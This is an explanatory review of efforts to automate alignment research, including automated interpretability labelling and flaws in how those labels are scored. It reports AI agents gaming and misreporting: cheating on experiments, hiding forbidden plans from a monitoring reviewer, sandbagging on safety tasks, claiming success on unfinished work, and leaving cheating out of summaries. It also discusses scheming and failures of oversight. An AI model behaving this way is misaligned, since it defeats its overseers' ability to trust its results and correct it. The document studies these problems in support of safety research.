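The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts in the main experiment, including the agents' chains of thought, and the researchers counted 39 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In two thirds of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. One resubmission reached the top three for its fault, but no cheating attempt became a winning method.

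Even a rate of 2.4% works out at about four attempts per fault. A search keeps only the highest score, so a single successful, unnoticed cheat could win. The 2.4% is also a minimum, because it counts only what the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

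In April, agents found shortcuts in the data and ways to extract correct answers from the scoring system. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. A score is therefore most credible when the agents could neither see nor query the test and someone has read the winning method.

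Even a score obtained without cheating covers only what the benchmarks measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower than the half-hour training runs in this study.

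### Comparing agents with human researchers

Agents did better than people in both studies, but neither study had people and agents do the same job. In the April study, the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800.

In August, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas. They averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to describe a method, which Anthropic's team then carried out. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents saw the result of every attempt.

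The scoring made this a serious disadvantage. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or did too much damage to the model's other abilities. For social bias and reward hacking, every human idea scored zero, and the only human idea for power seeking failed the ability check. A researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem on a second try.

The most striking comparison in Anthropic's summary is also the least fair, because it sets the agents' best results against the average human idea. On deception, the agents' best results closed 85% of the headroom, averaged over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. The best human idea closed about 68%, compared with 82% for the agents' best method in the main run. These two methods were similar, since both trained the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

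Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AAR at $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. The April figure for an AAR was $22 an hour, but that included the computing used to train and test the small models. The $4 covers only inference, which means running the Claude model that does the research. The two studies also used different Claude models and ran different experiments, so the figures don't show that agents became five times cheaper between April and August.

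The hourly rates also don't account for how many hours the agents worked. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not much less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. Training 150 models for half an hour each adds 75 hours of GPU time. But for that money the agents produce about 150 tested methods, while the researcher produces one untested idea. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours and about $130 of inference to beat the best human idea.

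The studies provide good evidence that agents that can test their ideas do better than experts who can't, at a modest price. They don't show that agents would beat experts who could run the same experiments, either themselves or using agents. Chen and colleagues treat the August result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

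### Whether many experiments can replace research taste

A common objection to automated research is that models lack what researchers call "taste", a sense of which untested ideas are likely to work. In its account of the April study, Anthropic replies that the sheer number of experiments might make up for this.

A calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose each of an agent's ideas has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, and the agent can test 150 of them. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. A researcher whose ideas each have a 10% chance of working, but who can test only three, has a 27% chance of success. The agent's advantage depends on quick experiments. If each one took so long that the agent could test only five ideas, its chance of success would be about 5%.

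In the August study, Chen and colleagues tested part of this claim directly by running 30 searches that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help either. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

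This is good evidence that agents don't need to start from an expert's idea when experiments are cheap and a program can score them. But every search began with a survey of published research, so it doesn't show that agents can do without human taste entirely. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. Such similar attempts are far from independent, so 150 of them are worth less than the calculation implies.

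Making the agents' ideas more varied sometimes helped. In April, the agents made much more progress when each started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions they soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. In August, the researchers repeated two of the searches with a rule that another model had to rate each proposal as surprising. The share of headroom closed rose from 23% to 34% for sycophancy and stayed at 41% for power seeking. In the Petri audits, however, the method found under this rule was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

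People also used their judgement to decide what the agents should measure. Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, as the work shifts from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting flaws in the evaluations. Designing them also takes taste, which more experiments on a badly chosen benchmark can't replace.

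### The case for more benchmarks

If a lack of good tests is what limits this research, one response is to build more of them. In November 2026, frmsaul proposed a large collection of scored safety tasks, provisionally named AISafetyResearchBench, which hasn't been built yet. Narrower benchmarks already exist, including SAEScientist-Bench and AuditBench, which covers methods of auditing models for alignment problems. AI companies also build or buy scored safety tasks for internal use, and at least two small firms specialise in making them.

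frmsaul's main argument is that AI companies improve what they measure. They already have benchmarks for the ability to do AI research in general, and models are getting better at it. A well-known benchmark for safety research could encourage companies to compete on that too, and would create more demand for tasks on which to train models. It could also show researchers which kinds of work they can safely hand over, and to which models.

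Another possible use is to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. frmsaul cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra had done this on safety research tasks. A low score wouldn't prove sandbagging, because the model might just be bad at the work, but it would be more suspicious if the same model did well on comparable tasks unrelated to safety.

In the August results, agents that worked towards a single test often found methods that were useless elsewhere. Companies competing on one public leaderboard for such a benchmark might train models with the same weakness. A large and varied collection of tasks would help, especially if its owners kept some tasks secret and replaced them regularly.

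frmsaul doesn't expect scored tasks to cover all of safety research. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, work out how AI systems might cause harm, and make sense of surprising results. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number at all, such as whether a safety technique that works on today's models will still work on more capable ones.

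## Alignment research whose results are hard to check

Conceptual work in alignment research includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. It also includes building threat models (accounts of how an AI system might cause harm), developing theories of concepts such as goals and agency, and weighing many separate results to judge whether a model is safe to release.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model would deceive people when a lot was at stake. A researcher proposes a test of 500 questions that put the model under pressure to lie. A program can run the test and count the lies, but it can't check whether the test is a good one. That would require comparing the model's answers with its behaviour in a truly dangerous situation, which nobody can safely set up. A second test might help check the first, but then someone would have to decide whether the second test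 measures the right thing.

Carlsmith calls research conceptual if people have to judge it without experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. Einstein's theory of relativity wouldn't count, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. People can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have been much worse at this than at judging physics or biology. Philosophers, for example, still disagree about many of their central questions.

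Researchers can often judge alignment work that no program can score. In one study that Carlsmith cites, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more broadly. Other researchers can repeat the study and test rival explanations. Carlsmith thinks automating this kind of work should be about as feasible as automating biology, with the advantage that the experiments run at computer speed.

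A task can be easy to check even if it lacks clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They are concerned only about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

### Why sceptics expect little from the tools

In March 2023, John Wentworth, who studies the theoretical foundations of alignment, argued that most people who wanted to build AI tools for the field would build the wrong ones. He reasoned that a tool is valuable only if it speeds up whatever is holding the research back. Coding was rarely what held his own research back, since coding an experiment took hours or days, whereas working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months. A theorem prover could show that a mathematical definition didn't lead to the desired result, but not how close the definition was to a better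 one.

Wentworth's last premise is that only people who have done this research know what slows it down, and most aspiring tool-builders haven't done it. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) likewise argues that a user-interface designer has to be an expert, or work closely with one, to know which mistakes the interface should prevent.

The premise about coding fits Wentworth's theoretical work better than the training experiments that Anthropic automated. The premise about tool-builders is a warning about who should build the tools, and projects can act on it. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* suggests that doing a lot of alignment research may be a great way to learn how to automate it.

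Wentworth's objection to handing over the research itself is harder to answer. A client who doesn't understand a problem may ask for the wrong thing, and can't tell a real expert from a confident impostor. Worse, the client may not notice that the work has failed, so trial and error won't help. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. Interpretability tools show that the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The person's boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts its answer, even though the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan will work.

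A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, much as OpenAI argued for its own plan. If that were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer therefore thinks a cautious organisation could get some value from AI-generated research by moving slowly and examining each proposal, but a reckless one could easily convince itself of a bad plan with an AI's help. Ignorance does make outsourcing dangerous, but this seems a fair limit on Wentworth's argument, because a client can know enough to judge an answer without knowing enough to produce it.

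In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski, whose research combines mathematics and philosophy, reports finding language models useful for programming but getting "just garbage" on technical safety questions. The two tasks seemed comparable, because both involve turning an informal description into a formal one. With code, however, Demski could keep pointing out problems until the program worked. In discussions of alignment, the models enthusiastically agreed with whatever Demski said and summarised it back, and when they attempted an argument, it was usually wrong.

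Demski presents this as a general impression, not a systematic test, and mentions another possible explanation. Language models help beginners more than experts, so Demski may be a better safety researcher than programmer. The essay proposes pairing safety researchers with engineers, who would build tools for them and improve the tools based on their feedback. It also recommends that the safety researchers have their own approach to alignment. Otherwise, a project to make AI useful for alignment research may end up helping only people who work on that same goal.

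In the debate over OpenAI's plan, in about 2022, some people also argued that real progress on alignment requires strong goal-directed reasoning, which means choosing a distant aim, planning towards it, and changing course when an approach fails. On this view, weak tools can't reason this way, so they can only assist, as a word processor does. A system that could reason this way might also pursue goals its developers never intended and hide them, which safety researchers call scheming. The tools would therefore be either too weak to help much or too dangerous to trust.

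Carlsmith has heard a strong version of this view, that any AI doing serious science at the level of the best humans would scheme by default. Carlsmith replies that a field can have a long-term goal without every contributor sharing it. An AI system could work on a limited task with a short-term target, and people could decide how its results fit into the larger project. People can also look for scheming and try to prevent it.

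The automated researchers of 2026 chose and ran experiments for days at a time, which weakens the claim that safe tools can only assist. But they worked on scored tasks, which require much less of the open-ended planning that the argument is about. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research makes the argument's other claim, that stronger systems are dangerous, harder to dismiss.

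### What newer models have changed

Demski mostly used versions of Claude from before Claude 3. He says in a footnote that Claude 3 seemed somewhat better, though its programming ability had probably improved as much. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and he found them helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. It is therefore no longer fair to call what models can contribute to such a discussion "garbage".

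AI models may not be able to do this work unsupervised. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long and difficult tasks, the models often left out the trickier parts and reported success. Greenblatt thought their ability to make their work look good was improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially where it was hard to check. On very hard-to-check tasks, such as conceptual writing, they seemed to "barely try at all".

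A second copy of the model could review the work, but the first copy's account often misled it. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if their instructions didn't specify what kind to look for. In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to combine several attempts at a scored task and describe how they differed. One attempt involved blatant cheating. The model didn't make this clear in its summary, but said so immediately when asked.

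Greenblatt pushed the models to their limits, often by leaving them to work alone for long periods, and expects people who supervise them closely on ordinary programming to see far fewer of these problems. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5, mainly because it could handle more text at once. Stronger models have come out since. Greenblatt saw about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But Greenblatt thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

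*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, gives a more reassuring account. It holds that people can still understand what current models are doing by reading their work directly, and need a model's help only when the record is very long. This is compatible with Greenblatt's experience, in which the flaws were often plain once someone asked about them, but it was hard to know when to ask.

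Wentworth has changed position only slightly. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth accepts that people will need to give some of the research to AI if powerful systems arrive soon, but still expects human understanding to be the main limit, because someone has to be able to tell "slop from actual progress".

### How much time scored tasks can free

A more modest reply to the sceptics is that if agents take over the scored tasks, people will have more time for everything else, including the work that is hard to check.

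The benefit depends on how much of the work agents can speed up. Suppose scored tasks take up a share *f* of the time a project needs, and agents make them *k* times as fast. If the project used to take one year, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *f* years and the scored part now takes *f*/*k* years. Therefore

total speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If scored tasks make up half the work and agents do them 20 times as fast, the total speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 1.9. Even if agents finished the scored tasks instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the total speed-up could not exceed 2.

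| Share of the work that is scored | Speed-up if agents are 20 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |

For a researcher like Wentworth, the gain would be small. If coding an experiment takes two days and deciding what to test takes twenty, eliminating the coding reduces the total from 22 days to 20, a 1.1-fold speed-up. A team that spends 90% of its time on training runs and measurements could get almost seven times as much done.

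Checking the agents' work reduces these gains. In the half-and-half case, if reviewing it takes people a tenth of the time they used to spend on scored tasks, this adds 0.05 years to a one-year project, and the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.7. Without that review time, a tool that doubled the speed of the hard-to-check half would raise the speed-up from 1.9 to 3.6. Once agents are fast at scored tasks, modest help with the rest speeds up a project more than any further improvement in the agents.

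The formula assumes that a project needs the same mix of work as before. Cheap experiments can change that mix by replacing some of the thinking, as they did for Anthropic's agents. *The Plan* doubts that this would work for the most basic problems in alignment, arguing that trial and error usually succeeds in engineering only after theory has narrowed the search. If that's right, the unscored share will stay large, and freeing people to work on it will roughly double the pace of a typical half-and-half project. That would help, but not enough for alignment research to keep up with much faster progress in AI.

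### Judging the work and judging how it was made

Carlsmith's reply is more ambitious because he aims to speed up the conceptual part too. He first distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. For example, a reader can evaluate a textbook on string theory by following its arguments, or by finding out who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it.

Most real judgements combine evaluating the output with evaluating the process that produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective finds a suspect's alibi convincing partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent so much consistent detail. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would prove very little. Similarly, people who review a colleague's paper usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right, but they may have no such evidence about an AI system.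 They therefore need better ways to judge the AI system's output, better evidence about its process, or both.

AI can help people judge outputs by dividing a hard question into easier ones, or two models can argue opposite sides while a person decides between them. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. Researchers can also gather evidence about the process that produced an output by looking inside the model, or by studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

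Carlsmith's main claim is that researchers can improve these methods by experiment, and that agents could run a great many of the experiments. The essay suggests several:

- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether a debate between models helps those people to find them.
- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce the results.
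- Train a model on physics problems of the lowest difficulty and test it at the next level. If its ability carries over, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for people to check.

In each case the researchers know the right answer, or can find it, while the people or models in the experiment don't. If a method succeeds, the researchers have grounds for using it where nobody knows the answer. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that such experiments could lead to AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, without major conceptual advances first. Those systems could then help with the conceptual research that he expects safe superintelligence to require.

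The plan could fail when it moves from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the task into pieces and models debated each one. Experts may be in the same position when they face research far beyond their own. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it also learns to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training won't teach the model what the developers want, and they have no direct way to find out.

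Commercial pressure may help, because companies also need ways to judge AI work in biology, engineering and business. But mistakes in alignment research may be harder to recover from. A company can try again if a flawed evaluation spoils its attempt to build a more capable model, but it may not be able to if the evaluation misses a flaw in the argument that a dangerous model is safe.

### Errors that survive review

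In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues described how an overall safety assessment could go wrong even if no AI system was scheming. The assessment would estimate how likely a new model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Somebody would produce this estimate by combining many pieces of research from AI agents and people. It could be persuasive but badly wrong, either because an individual result was mistaken or because the results were combined incorrectly.

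Bowkis and colleagues expect errors made by AI systems to be harder to find than those made by human researchers. Some will be mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test under the filename "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

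The paper cites evidence that current models misreport their work. On coding tasks designed to have no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would mislead anyone in ordinary research. But they show how a model can behave when it can't succeed, and an agent working on an unsolved alignment problem may often be in that position.

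Combining results is difficult even when each one is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model isn't scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%.

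Now suppose all ten papers share an assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance it is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers would look just as reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, roughly ninety times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would barely change that estimate. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share many assumptions, and reviewers may not know what they are.

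Other sciences have recovered from this kind of mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on the same process, because a company might discover its error only after it had released a dangerous model. The problem would get worse if agents also chose the measures of success they worked towards, since a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that used it.

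The paper is an argument and does not measure how often such errors occur, but it proposes ways to find out. Researchers could give agents the notes from a finished project and check whether the agents reach the right conclusions. Alternatively, one team could hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with help from agents.

### When training rewards what satisfies people

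Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for a related danger, that a powerful tool may steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. Training the tool on the wrong signal is enough to cause this, even if the tool doesn't seek power or intend to mislead anyone. Developers who can't independently check an explanation may ask people whether it was helpful and reward the model when they say yes. People tend to judge this poorly at the time, so the training may make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Demski's overly agreeable models show a mild form of the problem, which an expert could still recognise.

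Training could make flawed research harder to recognise. Suppose a model's research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 82 and miss 18. The developers then train the model to produce work that reviewers approve of, and the obvious errors disappear, leaving the subtle ones that reviewers usually miss.

If the training corrected all 90, only the 10 subtle errors remain. Reviewers find one and miss nine, and the research is better than before. If the training instead corrected only 70 and turned the other 20 into subtle errors, 30 subtle errors remain, and reviewers find three and miss 27. The research they accept then contains more errors than it did at the start. The two outcomes look nearly the same to reviewers, who find one error in the first case and three in the second.

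Such mistakes could affect very large decisions. In Forethought's example, a society hands over its future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreats digital minds that are. Using another AI system to judge the explanations may not help, because it could pass on its own errors, which could then grow. Forethought has no clear solution, but recommends studying how existing tools fail and looking for training methods that researchers have good reason to expect will lead towards the truth. Planting known errors, as in Carlsmith's proposed experiments, would at least let reviewers estimate how many errors they miss, but only of the kinds someone thought to plant.

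## Labelling the internal parts of models

When people can't check a model's work directly, they can look for evidence inside the model, but they first need to know what its internal parts respond to. Another model can inexpensively write a short label for each part. Checking whether the labels are right costs more, and in 2026 researchers found flaws in the usual methods for checking them.

### What a feature is

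As a language model processes text, each of its neurons produces a number, called an activation, for every token. Neurons can be hard to interpret because a single one may respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that models represent concepts as combinations of neurons, with each neuron taking part in many combinations.

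A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such combinations. It converts the list of numbers from one layer of the model into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and then approximately reconstructs the original list from the longer one. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature, and ideally it is nonzero only when the text involves one particular concept.

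Even a small model can have millions of features. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Each layer's output is a list of 2,048 numbers, and its autoencoder has 64 features for each number. That makes 131,072 features per layer, of which at most 32 are active on any token, and about 2.1 million across the whole model. The total is partly a choice, since the people who train an autoencoder decide how many features it has.

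### How a model writes a label

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active and asked for a short description of the pattern. To test the description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were no help.

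In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to features and made it cheaper. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. They then gave a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, a set of 40 short passages per feature with the active tokens marked, and asked what the passages had in common. For one feature, the passages included phrases about circling back and being forced to retreat, and the label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

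Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. At that rate, labelling every feature in Llama 3.2 1B would cost about $420.

If the second model sees only the passages on which a feature is most active, it tends to write a precise label that doesn't cover passages where the feature is weakly active. Showing it passages from the whole range of activity can lead to a label too vague to be useful. Some features are so rarely active that there are few passages to show. In one large autoencoder, 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens.

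A label of this kind describes what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the text that activated it. Because anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know a feature's effect, they also tried labelling features by changing their activation and describing how the output changed.

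### Testing and revising the labels

A single attempt at a label may miss something obvious. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built InterpAgent, a system that treats each label as a hypothesis and tests it:

1. **Start with a label.** The agent takes an existing label or writes one from the passages on which the feature is most active.
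2. **Make predictions.** For each candidate label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar texts, called controls, that shouldn't.
3. **Run the texts.** It feeds all 24 to the model under study and records the feature's activation.
4. **Score the candidates.** It uses seven measures. Some compare the feature's activation on the two sets of texts, while others test whether a language model can use the label to tell active texts from inactive ones. The agent ranks the candidates on each measure and averages the ranks.
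5. **Revise.** It looks at the measures on which a label did worst and writes new candidates to fix the weakness, for instance by narrowing a label that is too broad.
6. **Stop.** It finishes when the best label stops changing or the budget runs out. If labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports them all, because the feature may respond to more than one thing.

One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. The agent identified the texts as informal French, which the original label did not mention.

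Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured how often one of up to four revised labels ranked above the original, one-shot label. The last row of the table shows the rate expected if all five labels were equally good and ranked at random.

| Model writing the labels | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
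| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Five equally good labels | | 20% | 80% |

The win rates for Gemini and Claude are close to chance, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present these results as a consistent improvement. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first more often than any single revision. The agent may still help by picking the best of five labels, as it seems to have done for the French feature. A fairer test would compare only the one-shot label and the agent's final choice, on texts the agent did not use to make that choice.

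The rankings are also noisy, and twenty-four texts can evidently be too few to tell a good label from a bad one. Two of the revised labels for the French feature mean almost the same thing, as both describe informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Yet the feature was much more active on the predicted texts than on the controls in the test of one label, and less active in the test of the other.

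The extra testing is cheap in absolute terms. On 26 features, GPT-4o mini cost an average of $0.0002 per feature for a one-shot label and $0.0061 for the full process, which took 13 calls to the model and about three minutes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that a frontier model would cost under $0.13 per feature. That is probably too low, because the same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the measured cost. Correcting for this raises the frontier estimate to about $0.40. At these rates, labelling 1,000 features would cost $6 with GPT-4o mini and $400 with a frontier model. Labelling all the features in Llama 3.2 1B would cost about $13,000 and $850,000 respectively.

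It is therefore useful to know which features are worth the money. InterpAgent can search for them by comparing activations on different groups of texts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish ones. In a test on a model of Python code, it searched individual neurons instead of features. In under two minutes, it found two of the four neurons that human researchers had identified in about a day's work. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so its activations didn't distinguish the agent's groups of texts.

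### Scoring the labels

Andrylie and colleagues used a more basic method than InterpAgent's on the features they most wanted to understand. From the two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, they chose 540 that were each active mainly on one language. Having GPT-4.1 write the labels cost $5, or about a cent each. A model also scored the labels, but this cost $45, nine times as much, because each label required judgements on 200 examples.

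The scores came from two tests that Paulo and colleagues had introduced. In a detection test, a model uses the label to predict whether each passage would activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. The median accuracy was 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many tests report balanced accuracy, which prevents a model from scoring well just by giving the more common answer:

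balanced accuracy = (share of active passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly) / 2

Suppose a test has 20 active passages and five inactive ones. A model correctly accepts 18 of the active passages and rejects two of the inactive ones. It judged 20 of the 25 correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. A model that accepted every passage would also have an ordinary accuracy of 80%, but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

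A label can leave out the main point even when most labels in the set score reasonably well. In the study by Andrylie and colleagues, the label for one English-specific feature listed idioms, filler words, prepositions and dialogue patterns, but did not mention English. The labelling model had probably seen only English passages, so the language did not stand out. Controls in other languages, like those InterpAgent writes, might have revealed the omission.

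In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to make labels less vague by restricting the language used to write them. Their notation has separate symbols for an exact word, the forms of a word, and a category of meaning, and a way to specify context. It can describe a feature that responds to colour words only in politics, as in "Green Party" but not "green apple". These labels did about as well as ordinary ones in automated tests, and their median length was 41 characters, against 139 for one common method. Shorter, more consistent labels are easier for people to check, which matters because recent work still needed skilled people to rewrite machine-made labels.

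### Scoring well without the explanation

In December 2026, Xupeng Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* showed that a high score may provide no information about the label. Chen studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse features and their labels. A typical test of a GPT-2 feature has 20 active passages and five inactive ones.

The problem comes from how the software marks tokens. In an active passage, it marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. An inactive passage has no such tokens, so the software marks some at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation in the active passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software doesn't mark in the active passages, so inactive passages end up with more marks, 3.6 on average compared with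 1.9.

Anyone who knows how many marks the inactive passages have can reject every passage with that number and accept the rest. In one stored test, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so this rule classified all 25 passages correctly. Across 1,001 tests of 500 random GPT-2 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had taken the tests and were given the labels.

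The rule has an advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks in the inactive passages. Another rule used only the marks, and accepted any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in that test. On 500 new GPT-2 features, this rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. 27 tests of Gemma, a newer model, were too few to tell whether the rule did better than the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from a public version of the software, which correctly reproduced the order of the passages in every stored test.

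Older tests have similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia centres most of its GPT-2 passages on the token with the highest activation. Someone who predicts activity only on the middle token gets an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations, without looking at the label or the text.

These results don't show that the models were counting marks. The models were no less likely to accept an active passage when it had the number of marks typical of an inactive one. Chen then rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive passages followed the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original models, barely changed from 0.861. A score of 0.86 is much better evidence on the new test, because a rule that ignores the label no longer does better than guessing.

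The finding casts doubt on how high the scores are, but it doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. A flaw that raises every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Chen compared one model's scores for 49 features on the stored passages and on new ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. This is only weak reassurance, because when Chen deliberately added a similar flaw to real data, the statistical test for distorted rankings missed it in all 200 trials. Chen also rescored one published comparison between two sets of features, and the difference hardly changed.

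Chen recommends four changes:

- Report the score of the best rule that doesn't use the label next to the model's score.
- Cut passages at random positions, so that the most active token isn't always in the middle.
- Mark inactive passages according to the same pattern as active ones.
- When a model predicts activations, report separately how well it predicts which tokens within a passage are active. Otherwise it can get much of its score just by recognising which passages are active overall.

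Chen also proposes swapping in the wrong label, because if the score stays high, it doesn't depend on having the right one. On passages cut at random positions, the predictions of a commercial model called Jev correlated at 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right labels, and at 0.013 when it was given the wrong ones. Jev was therefore using the labels, although its predictions were far from perfect.

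A label can pass a sound test even if the feature reveals nothing the model has learned, because the feature may only respond to an easily described pattern in the text. Heap and colleagues, whose work Chen cites, found that features from a model with random weights scored close to those from a trained model.

### Agents that may already know the answer

Researchers also use agents to explain circuits, which are groups of model parts that carry out a task together. Many of these parts are attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. In a well-known example, GPT-2 continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that John appears twice, others suppress that name, and others copy Mary into the answer.

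In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each part of a known circuit does. For example, the agent could write new sentences, see which words a head attended to, or replace a head's output with its output on a different sentence. It took about 14 such steps per part. Another model then compared the agent's explanations with those human experts had published for six circuits.

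The agent agreed with the experts fairly often, but no more often than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go. Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing only the final answers ignores the agent's ability to test its ideas on new sentences. That ability is an advantage if it leads to better explanations, but this comparison gave no evidence that it did.

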